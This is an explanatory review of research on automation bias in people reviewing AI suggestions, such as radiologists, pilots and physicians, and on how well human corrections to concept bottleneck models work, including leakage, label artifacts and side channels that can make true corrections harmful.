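The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if correcting took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Correcting takes extra effort in most interfaces for reviewing intermediate judgements too, because accepting a value takes no action and changing it takes at least a click.

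### Showing an assessment or recommending an action

People might stay more alert if a system showed them what it had found and left the decision to them. Much of the appeal of readable intermediate judgements depends on this idea, and human-factors researchers have tested a version of it.

They usually describe the options with a scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who divided automation into four stages. In breast ultrasound, the stages might look like this:

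1. **Information acquisition:** the software finds a lesion in the scan and enlarges it.
2. **Information analysis:** it describes the margin as irregular and estimates the probability of cancer.
3. **Decision and action selection:** it recommends a biopsy.
4. **Action implementation:** it books the biopsy.

Designers can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all. Concept values belong to information analysis. So does a species label or malignancy score, because it is an assessment of the situation, not a recommendation about what to do. The steps of an agent's plan belong to action selection.

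Crocoll and Coury (1990) made one of the first comparisons between aids that give status information and aids that recommend actions. Participants in a simulated air-defence task used an imperfect aid to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. The aid's errors did more damage when it recommended what to do than when it only gave the status of the aircraft.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested the idea on 27 pilots, each of whom flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot has to know where the ice is. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the display was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate command displays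 reduced performance more than inaccurate status displays.

This result supports showing the assessment, but it also shows that a wrong one can mislead. The ice's location is effectively an intermediate judgement, and pilots who were given the wrong location would have done better with no assessment.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found that the advantage depends on how reliable the system is. Their 18 participants chose which units should engage which targets in a military simulation. One kind of aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended choices in different ways. When the aids were right 80% of the time, mistaken recommendations reduced accuracy more than mistaken information did. When the aids were right only 60% of the time, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy.

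Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, including these three. They ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with performance, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (+0.51) but worse performance after the automation failed (−0.34). The correlations were stronger (+0.68 and −0.90) in the six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects an action.

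In the second pair of figures, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for showing assessments and withholding recommendations when the concern is wrong outputs. Onnasch and colleagues instead counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness of the situation, and the correlation for that broader measure across all the experiments was −0.29.

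The figure of −0.90 also appears to come from only two of the six experiments. The researchers ranked designs by whether the differences between them were significant and ignored the size of those differences. With only two or three designs to rank, a single significant difference can bring the correlation close to 1 or −1. The icing and air-defence experiments are therefore better evidence about wrong outputs than the meta-analysis that includes them.

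Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their emergent behaviour can't be predicted from laboratory data. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts in realistic simulations. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but so few experiments were very unlikely to reveal such an effect.

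The hardest step is generalizing from these displays to a concept bottleneck model. The pilots with the status display saw no recommendation, so they had to think about the ice to decide what to do. The sparrow program shows the species label along with the six boxes, so a birdwatcher who wants to name the bird can read the label and skip the boxes, losing the benefit of having to work from them. None of the three experiments compared a display of features alone with a display of features plus an answer.

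Some evidence on that comparison comes from another setting. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, describes earlier work in which people made decisions about nutrition. People who got an AI's explanation without a recommendation thought harder about its output than people who got both, and they learned more than people who had no AI support. These results don't show whether they would also have been better at catching a wrong explanation.

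### Professionals who saw wrong AI output

In the best-known medical experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and grade them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade from a simulated AI, which the radiologists believed was real. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

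*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong instead of right, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. The review cautions against applying these numbers to ordinary practice because no real AI was involved.

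More recent trials have used real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

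That difference is an average over all six cases. If the harm occurred only in the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points per case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average also includes people who never saw the bad advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether physicians with flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about the AI's likely accuracy raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

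Pathologists seem to have been much harder to mislead. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias "in its purest form" in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent. This does not fit the attention account well, though the researchers note that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect. They did find signs that errors became more severe under time pressure.

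*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 of those 120 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output.

Results may vary partly because studies use different participants and tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found it used online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The bias was much weaker in the studies that found it among experts doing realistic tasks. The mammography experiment is an exception, since its radiologists were doing something very close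 to their usual work.

Most of these trials showed people a finished answer. Those that also showed supporting material are closer to reviewing a model's intermediate judgements, and their results are not very encouraging. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. Some saw only the AI's label, and others saw written reasoning, highlighted passages or both. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions in any form made more wrong decisions than people who saw none. With the label alone, the tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and the lay participants in 76%. Highlighting the relevant passages should have made the AI's error easier to spot, but it made no notable difference.

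Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what happens when an AI cites its sources. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions by themselves, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, together with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

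When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Looking at the evidence evidently did not protect them when it seemed to fit a wrong answer. However, the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so physicians who were already inclined to change their minds may have judged the citations more generously.

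### When following the system is sensible

In all of these experiments, people look foolish in the cases where the system was wrong, but they didn't know which cases those were. If a system is usually right when it disagrees with someone, and she can't tell when it's wrong, she does best to follow it every time. She will then follow all of its errors too, so a researcher who examines only those errors will find a very strong "bias", even though following the system was the person's best choice.

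This defence partly applies to the radiologists in the mammography experiment. The first ten suggestions they saw were all correct. By Laplace's rule of succession, someone who began with no idea of the system's accuracy should then expect the next suggestion to be right with probability 11/12, or about 92%. The radiologists graded only about 80% of mammograms correctly even when the suggestions were correct, so deferring to the system was reasonable. The accuracy of the suggestions then dropped to 70% without warning.

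Skitka's students had less excuse for not checking the gauges. They knew the gauges were always right, so a look at the relevant gauge would have settled any disagreement with the aid. Their only justification for not looking was to save attention for the joystick task, but they seem to have gained little from this, because the aid did not improve their performance on that task.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews ways of measuring whether people rely on AI appropriately, that is, whether they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Counting how often people agree with the AI can't show this, because a person who agrees with everything scores perfectly. A better design records each person's own answer first, then shows them the AI's answer and lets them revise theirs. Researchers can then calculate how often people adopt the AI's answer when they were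 wrong and it was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. Someone who always defers to the AI would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

Chanda and colleagues used this design, as did *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), in which clinicians judged diseases of the larynx before and after seeing an AI's assessment. Readers can also use the published counts to calculate how accurate people would have been if they had always followed the AI.

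| | Dermatology questions | Diseases of the larynx |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy unaided | 71% | 50% |
| Accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | 83% | 57% |
| Accuracy if they had always followed the AI | 88% | 67% |
| Adopted the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 64% | 39% |
| Resisted it when it was wrong and they were right | 65% | 76% |

In both studies, people did better with the AI than without it, and would have done better still by always following it. The dermatology physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times, and failed to adopt its right answer 61 times. Under-reliance was therefore more common than the "false reliance" that the study's title warns of. But a physician who abandons a correct diagnosis may do more harm than one who fails to correct a wrong one.

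It was also sensible for physicians to be more influenced by answers with supporting citations. In cases where either CORA or the physician was right, but not both, CORA was right 84% of the time when the physician thought a citation supported its answer, and 67% of the time when she didn't. But in the minority of cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, it badly misled physicians.

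Clinicians in the larynx study had a different weakness, in that they tended to keep their own answers and had little or no ability to tell when the AI was right. When its answer differed from theirs, they adopted it 39% of the time if it was right and 30% of the time if it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The cases the AI got wrong were also harder for the clinicians, who were right in 39% of them unaided, compared with 55% of the others. Shared errors are especially hard to notice, because the person has no better answer to compare with the AI's.

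Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general willingness to follow advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. An experiment that compares AI advice with no advice can't separate this general willingness from trust in machines.

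Blind agreement is still a poor policy for someone whose job is to correct intermediate judgements. If she accepts every value, she finds no errors and adds nothing to the model's accuracy, even if each acceptance was sensible. Her usefulness depends on the second of the two rates, which applies to cases that may come up once in fifty boxes, and on whether she looks at the right box.

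## What perfectly accurate corrections achieve

If the birdwatcher never overlooked a wrong box or misjudged a feature, the first two premises would hold for every photograph. The effect of her corrections on the output would then depend only on how the model uses them. No real person is this reliable, so researchers test this case with simulated corrections.

### The simulated test

The researchers start with photographs that the model did not see in training. For each one, the concept predictor g produces its list of values. The researchers replace one of these with the value that annotators recorded, run the answer predictor f again and check the answer. They then replace a second value, a third and so on. If S is the set of concepts replaced so far, the output is

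ŷ = f(c_S, ĉ_rest),

where c_S holds the recorded values of the concepts in S and ĉ_rest holds the model's own values for the others. Averaging over all the photographs gives a curve of error against the number of concepts replaced.

The researchers replace every value, including those that were already right, which can help in a way that a person's clicks could not. In the earlier table, the program's value for "crested head" was +0.1, a correct but weak "present" if the bird has a crest. Replacing it with +1 raises the total from −0.7 to +0.2 and changes the output to "Savannah". A birdwatcher would see that the blue box was already right and leave it alone.

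### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues ran the original version of this test on two tasks. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other identified 200 species of bird from 112 concepts. Many bird concepts, such as red wings and black wings, are alternative answers to the same question, so they replaced these as a group, as if a person had named the wing colour.

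They compared three ways of training: *independent* (f learns from recorded values), *sequential* (f learns from g's predictions) and *joint* (f and g learn together). The table shows the errors before any correction. The X-ray errors are root-mean-square errors, measured in grades.

| Training | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
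| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard model without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

For the X-rays, the researchers ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one alone had helped on a separate set of images, then corrected them in that order for every knee. Replacing two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they chose groups of concepts at random, and error also fell substantially, but only after they had replaced several groups.

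Independent training did slightly worse than the other methods on X-rays before any correction, but did best once all ten concepts were set to their recorded values. This makes sense, because f had learned from recorded values and corrections supply more of them. In sequential or joint training, f learns from g's predictions instead, and true values can differ from those. Corrections also worked best on the independently trained bird model, although the joint model was more accurate before correction. A developer who picks the model that is most accurate before correction may therefore pick one that benefits less from corrections.

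Part of the joint bird model's disadvantage arose because its f took raw scores as input. Raw scores have no natural value for "present", so the researchers substituted a high score from the training data. Corrections worked better in another joint model that used probabilities, but its error before correction was 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

True corrections made one X-ray model slightly worse. Koh and colleagues had trained this control model to put far more weight on the grade than on the concepts, so its concept values no longer matched their names well. High concept accuracy doesn't guarantee useful corrections either. When they replaced a three-layer f with a linear one, accuracy before correction stayed about the same but corrections became less effective, and they could not explain why.

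### A comparison with shuffled labels

Correcting a model's concept values might improve its accuracy for reasons unrelated to the concepts' meanings. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. For each image, they raised the model's value for every concept labelled as present by a modest fixed amount. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The change corrected 41% of the model's wrong answers and made 2.7% of its right answers wrong.

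The researchers then shuffled the labels, so that they raised the same number of values per image but for the wrong concepts. Accuracy was 81.08%, slightly below its starting value. On birds, the real labels raised accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%, while the shuffled ones reduced it to 53.54%. The benefit depended on which concepts the researchers raised.

The result also depended on how far the researchers raised the values. The 87.06% came from the best of five edits. Doubling the increase gave 84.69%, and doubling it again gave 77.26%, which is worse than no correction. When the researchers replaced all the values with the labels, accuracy fell to 49.41%. The labels recorded only whether an object detector had found a concept, so using them discarded the model's graded values and treated every concept the detector missed as absent.

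Shuffling can't rule out the possibility that the labels gave away the answer. The researchers had the detector check only for concepts on the list for the image's true class. A photograph of a barber chair could therefore be labelled with features of barber chairs, but not with features listed only for barbershops. People who checked a sample judged 90.7% of the detected concepts to be visible, so the labels were mostly true, but drawing them only from the true class's list favoured the right answer.

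A separate check by Shi and colleagues suggests that this selection matters a great deal. They removed every concept that was not on the true class's list, which adds no information about the particular photograph beyond its class. Accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, almost as much as with the corrections. The same step slightly reduced accuracy in a version of the model trained to treat concepts outside the list as unknown instead of absent. The shuffled comparison therefore shows that the concepts' identities matter, but not how much of the gain came from describing the image rather than giving clues to its class.

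### Choosing which concept to correct

Koh and colleagues' independently trained bird model gets about 3.4% of its concept values wrong, or roughly four per photograph, so checking them in random order spends most of the effort on values that are already correct.

One remedy is to start with the concepts the model is least sure about, those with a predicted probability closest to 50%. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared this rule with several others in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. To halve the error on birds, they had to replace 12 concepts in order of uncertainty, compared with 43 in random order. The advantage was smaller when they replaced whole groups of concepts, with 7 of the 28 groups needed, compared with 11 in random order.

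This rule's weakness is that a model can be confidently wrong. In the sparrow table, "striped chest" has a value of −0.6, far from the undecided value of zero, so it would be corrected fifth out of six. Shin and colleagues also tried correcting the largest actual errors first, which worked exceptionally well. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the true values in advance, but it shows how much room there is for better rules.

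Uncertainty also says nothing about whether a concept matters to the answer. Another of their rules therefore estimates how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers would move if someone settled the concept:

expected change = p × D(present) + (1 − p) × D(absent).

Here p is the model's probability that the concept is present, and D measures how much the answer probabilities would change in each case. This rule did best on photographs of skin lesions, though its advantage over random order was smaller than the gains on birds.

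Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined uncertainty and influence with the cost of asking. Their program gives each concept the score

α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost,

and asks the person about the concept with the highest score. It then updates its prediction and repeats the process until the budget runs out. The researchers tuned the weights α, β and γ on separate data. With five questions, accuracy was 5–10% higher than with competing methods on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays.

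Their measure of influence can miss a useful question because it averages the current answer's probability over the concept's possible values before comparing it with the present probability. Suppose "Savannah" now has a probability of 50%, which would rise to 90% if the chest were striped and fall to 10% if it were plain. If both are equally likely, the average is still 50%, so the measured influence is zero even though asking about the chest would nearly settle the answer. The expected-change rule avoids this because it measures the size of each change before averaging.

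Some concepts can take much more human effort to judge than others. On a chest X-ray, a non-expert can recognise a support device, but some findings need a radiologist. After consulting experts, Chauhan and colleagues gave easy, moderate and difficult findings effort scores of 1, 3 and 10. Using these scores to choose which findings to ask about gave better results for the same total effort. Computing time hardly matters by comparison. Shin and colleagues put the human effort at about 0.7 seconds per bird concept, while the 226 runs of f that the expected-change rule needs would take less than a hundredth of a second.

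In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) chose combinations of concepts to correct instead of single ones. They trained a set of small decision trees to imitate f, then looked for the combinations whose contribution varied most between the possible answers. They tested this on TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset in which each species' backgrounds change between training and testing. The tree model needed 7 corrections to match the accuracy a linear model reached after 30.

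Each of those "corrections" could cover three concepts, however, so seven could mean as many as 21 values. The two models also had different answer predictors, and only the tree model received plain yes-or-no values, so the order of the questions can't explain the whole difference. When Shen and colleagues varied only the order and kept the same linear predictor, the order chosen by the trees still did much better than the one based on the linear model's own weights.

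### Updating related concepts

In all these tests, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. But a birdwatcher's report of a striped chest is also some evidence that the sides are streaked. The sparrow program does not use this evidence and keeps its value of +0.7 for "plain sides".

*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network between g and f to use this evidence. After each correction, the network takes the whole list of concept values and revises only those that nobody has corrected. The revised list then goes to f and also determines which concept to ask about next. If knowing that the chest is streaked leaves little doubt about the sides, the next question can be about the throat.

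The network learns these relationships from simulated corrections on the training data, so developers need no new labels and can add it to a finished model. Without the network, a standard model needed 13 corrections per photograph to raise its accuracy on birds from about 68% to 90%. In some of Singhi and colleagues' tests, realignment cut the corrections needed to reach a given accuracy by more than 70%.

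The method relies on features occurring in their usual combinations. If a sparrow had a striped chest but unusually plain sides, the network could change a correct value for the sides into a wrong one. A mistaken correction would also spread to related concepts, but this cannot happen in a simulation where every correction matches the records.

### What counts as a true value

The "true values" recorded for the bird photographs are not fully reliable. Each label came from one crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and the workers sometimes disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. To resolve these disagreements, Koh and colleagues gave a label to every photograph of a species if more than half of that species' photographs already had it. Many later studies did the same.

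Every photograph of a species therefore has the same list of 112 values. When Shin and colleagues replaced all of the model's predicted values with the listed ones, the error on birds fell to 0%. This is weak evidence of how well a perfect observer could correct the model, because the complete list works as a code for the species and each correction reveals part of that code.

Some of the corrections treated as true are false. Most photographs of black terns show black underparts, but a minority show white ones, and the majority vote labels the underparts black in all of them. If the model correctly detects white underparts in one of the minority, the simulated correction changes white to black, and the model becomes more likely to answer "black tern".

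Species labels also include features that a photograph doesn't show. Koh and colleagues tried to avoid inserting these by setting hidden features to "absent", which is often false too. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model already had every concept right. Accurate corrections should have changed nothing, but error rose to more than seven times its original level. A real observer who couldn't tell whether a feature was present could leave the model's value unchanged.

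Rules for choosing which concepts to ask a person about can make the problem worse, because a model is often least certain about features hidden in the image. In one example from Chauhan and colleagues, the program chose a tail colour lost in shadow and the shape of a folded wing. They present this as a strength, since a simpler rule had chosen features that were plainly visible. But a person looking at the same photograph might be unable to identify either feature, while the simulation could supply both from the species label.

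Shin and colleagues also ran the test with the original labels for each photograph. Correcting concepts in random order or in order of uncertainty did not reduce the error. Correcting the largest errors first helped only up to about ten concepts, after which the error began to rise. The original labels contain the crowdworkers' mistakes, so this is weaker evidence against corrections than it seems, but it does show that the strong bird results depend on the majority vote.

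The knee X-rays have a milder version of the same problem. Radiologists labelled each image separately, but they assessed most of the concepts only in participants who had at least a certain grade of arthritis in one or both knees. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues recorded zeros, as earlier researchers had. Some of the "true" values therefore came from the grade that the model was supposed to predict.

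Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, gave an even more direct hint to their model, which identifies an image from written captions. To simulate a person's correction, they added the most characteristic phrase for the image's true class to each caption. A person would already have to know the species to choose that phrase. Accuracy on the 20 bird species that the model most often got wrong rose from 41.7% to 55.5%.

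### Results that do not depend on species labels

The bird experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many corrections a real person would need to make, or how accurate the model would be afterwards. The best evidence that true corrections can work comes from an artificial task with known true values. Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of robots and had models sort them into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", by their body parts. A program drew every robot, so the researchers knew exactly which parts each one had.

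| Concepts available to the model | No corrections | Up to one | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the relevant ones | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Incomplete description of the feet | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |

A standard neural network without concepts was right 88% of the time. The concept bottleneck model, when given all the relevant concepts, was less accurate at first but overtook it after at most one correction per robot. A single correction helped this much because the researchers chose the concepts most likely to change the prediction, and because the model could detect knees no better than chance. Most of the benefit came from correcting that known weakness.

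With the incomplete set of concepts, the model was still less accurate than the standard network after the researchers corrected every concept value. The concepts covered six foot shapes from the training pictures, but the test pictures included four others. For the 40% of robots with unfamiliar feet, all six shapes were correctly marked "absent", but this did not show whether the feet were pointed or flat, the distinction that mattered. The model classified 77% of these robots correctly, and 92% of the rest.

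Real concept sets are often incomplete in this way. Shin and colleagues used 22 concepts to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, with expert labels for each image. After they replaced the model's predictions for all 22 concepts with the expert labels, the average error across the two classes was still around 29%.

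## How a true correction can worsen the answer

A true correction improves the answer only if the model uses the concept as its name suggests and the change affects the answer. Koh and colleagues' control model did not use its concepts as their names suggest, and it got slightly worse under true corrections. These conditions mostly fail when concept values carry extra information or when other information reaches the answer predictor without passing through the concepts.

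### Information hidden in a concept's value

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an incomplete concept set. In a collection of clothing pictures, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops". A model given only the concept "top" can't distinguish the three, and if they are equally common it will be right a third of the time.

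The model can get around this limit because its value for "tops" is a graded number. Suppose joint training leads the concept predictor g to give T-shirts a value near 0.6, pullovers 0.75 and shirts 0.9 (invented numbers). All three are above 0.5, so the screen correctly shows "tops" each time, while the answer predictor f identifies the garment from the exact value, which is called leakage.

Now suppose an unusual T-shirt gets a value of 0.45. The screen wrongly shows that it is not a top, but f still outputs "T-shirt" because 0.6 is the nearest of the three codes. A person notices the mistake and ticks "tops". This changes the value to 1, which is closest to the code for shirts, so f now misclassifies the T-shirt as a shirt.

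Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage as surplus accuracy, meaning how far a model beats the best possible predictor that knows only the true concepts. If the clothing model were right 90% of the time, its surplus would be about 57 percentage points. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead compare how much the model's value and the true concept each reveal about the answer:

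leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the collection contained only the three kinds of top, the true concept would give no information about the answer, but the model's exact value could determine it completely, which would give a score of 1. A second score measures how much information one concept's value gives about the other concepts.

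Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts describes. During training, the model may store clues about the spread in a concept such as tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread too.

Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from several datasets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also increased when training put little weight on concept accuracy, or when f was too simple to capture the real relationship between the concepts and the answer. When f is too simple, the concept predictor computes part of that relationship and encodes the result in the concept values.

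### Poor response to corrections as a sign of leakage

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, giving concept accuracy ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both got essentially every concept and answer right. When the researchers replaced all the concept values with the true ones, answer accuracy stayed at 100% for the model with the higher weight and fell to about 33% for the other.

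A person using the second model would have found nothing to correct, since every box was already right. The damage came from replacing graded values with full-strength ones. The same damage could still occur if an interface treated a click confirming a value as a correction.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that falling accuracy under corrections is a sign of leakage with "perfect specificity" but "poor sensitivity". A fall means that leakage is present, but leakage can also be present when accuracy rises. Across eight test settings, their main leakage score correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy lost to leakage after full correction.

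Other work fits this pattern. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that corrections made a model called CT-CBM less accurate, and attributes this to the loss of extra information that the overwritten values carried. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the researchers penalised such extra information during training, and accuracy then rose with each group of concepts they corrected.

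A good response to corrections is harder to interpret, as *concept embedding models* show. For each photograph, these models produce two lists of numbers per concept, one to use if the concept is present and one if it is absent. A correction selects one of the lists. Developers often train these models with random true corrections so that f learns to use them.

Parisini and colleagues found that in two of five datasets, the list for a concept's true value had become more informative about the answer than the list for its false value. A true correction would then help partly by selecting the more informative list. In the sparrow example, ticking "striped chest" might bring in a list that also contains hints of the bird's habitat. Those hints would improve the answer, along with the information that the chest is striped.

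### Combinations the answer predictor never saw

A true correction can also do harm without leakage. The answer predictor, f, learns from the combinations of values in its training data and may predict poorly on others. If stripes on the chest and streaks on the sides nearly always occur together, and g usually detects both or misses both, f will rarely be trained on one without the other. A birdwatcher who corrects only the chest therefore gives f a rare combination. If she also corrects the sides, the combination is a common one again.

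Verghese and colleagues point out that correcting only some of the concepts can lower accuracy even when the concept set is complete. A fall in accuracy after a partial correction is therefore weaker evidence of leakage than a fall after a full one.

Correcting more concept values can't always solve the problem. Developers often make up for an incomplete concept set by adding a *side channel*, a list of unnamed numbers z that f receives along with the concepts, so that ŷ = f(ĉ, z). In training, z adapts to the concept values g produces, including the wrong ones. A correction usually changes ĉ but not z, so z may no longer match the corrected values.

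Verghese and colleagues' measure of intervention harm, η(S) = R_S − R_∅, covers this case. With a side channel, the expected error after correcting the concepts in S is

R_S = E[L(y, f(ĉ^(S), z))],

where ĉ^(S) is the corrected list, L measures the error on one example, E averages over examples, and z stays fixed. They call the result *partial harm* if S leaves out some of the model's concepts, and *endpoint harm* if S includes them all.

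Harm is measured as an average, so a set of corrections can count as safe and still worsen the answer for particular birds, such as the Le Conte's sparrow with the unusually white throat. If the concept set is incomplete, correcting every box still leaves out the features that have no box.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage would make most concept-based models useless in practice. Labelling concepts is expensive, and developers can't foresee every concept a task will need. Automatic methods for finding concepts don't solve this, since models built with them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary neural networks. If the concepts leave out something important, f can be accurate only if it gets that information some other way.

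A model without leakage wouldn't necessarily explain its answers better either. It would still lack the missing concepts, so it could give only a partial account of why a bird belongs to one species, and it would be wrong more often. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes keeping *benign leakage*, which meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the extra information includes everything in the input that bears on the answer and that the true concepts leave out.
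- **Localisation:** what a concept contributes to the answer sits in the part of the model that a correction changes, with no second copy elsewhere.

To encourage this, developers can add a term to the training objective that penalises errors made after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = E[L(y, f(c, z))].

Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. The argument for localisation is less certain. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and the simplest one here is for f to read each concept from where corrections put it. Storing a second copy of the concept in the side channel would take extra work and bring no benefit.

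Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on a bird dataset, using only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model with a side channel of 500 numbers, trained with the new loss, was right 73.3% of the time before any corrections, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model that had only the concepts. The two were about equally good at detecting concepts. After several corrections, the side-channel model was more accurate than the concepts-only model with all 22 concepts corrected.

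Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the model with the side channel and the concept-only model shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two concept-only models with different random starting points (4.5). Without the new loss, the overlap was only 2.0. This suggests that both models used the named concepts in much the same way. But the model with the side channel may still have relied heavily on the 500 other numbers, because many small weights can add up to a large effect.

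The loss even made an ordinary neural network respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 of its internal values and overwrote them with the true concepts during training, but never directly trained the network to predict the concepts. The chosen values still came to track the concepts fairly well. Similar trends appeared on four other sets of concepts and images.

The bird labels again describe whole species, which could exaggerate the improvement from corrections. The comparison of 73.3% with 47.6% is less affected, because both figures were measured before any corrections.

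### A hidden factor misread

Suppose a diary says Monday's meeting is at ten and Tuesday's is at the same time. Tuesday's meeting is at ten, but Monday's is actually at eleven. If someone corrects only Monday's entry, readers will arrive on time on Monday but an hour late on Tuesday. Verghese and colleagues built a model with the same flaw to show that leakage can meet Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions almost perfectly and still make true corrections harmful.

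Their example has a named concept C and a hidden factor U, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The right answer is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The model's concept value Ĉ is wrong with probability p. Its side channel holds one bit, Z, which is 0 if U equals Ĉ and 1 otherwise. The answer predictor uses Ĉ and Z to work out U, then outputs Ĉ + bU.

Suppose b = 3, C = 1 and U = 0, so the right answer is 1, but the model wrongly sets Ĉ to 0. Then U equals Ĉ, so Z is 0, meaning "the same".

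| | Concept value | Side channel | Hidden factor as f reads it | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 (wrong) | 0, "the same" | 0 (right) | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 (right) | 0, "the same" | 1 (wrong) | 4 | 9 |

The correction fixes the concept, but f now applies "the same" to the corrected value, so it gets the hidden factor wrong. This happens every time someone corrects an error in this model. The expected squared error is therefore p before correction and b²p afterwards. With p = 5% and b = 3, it rises from 0.05 to 0.45.

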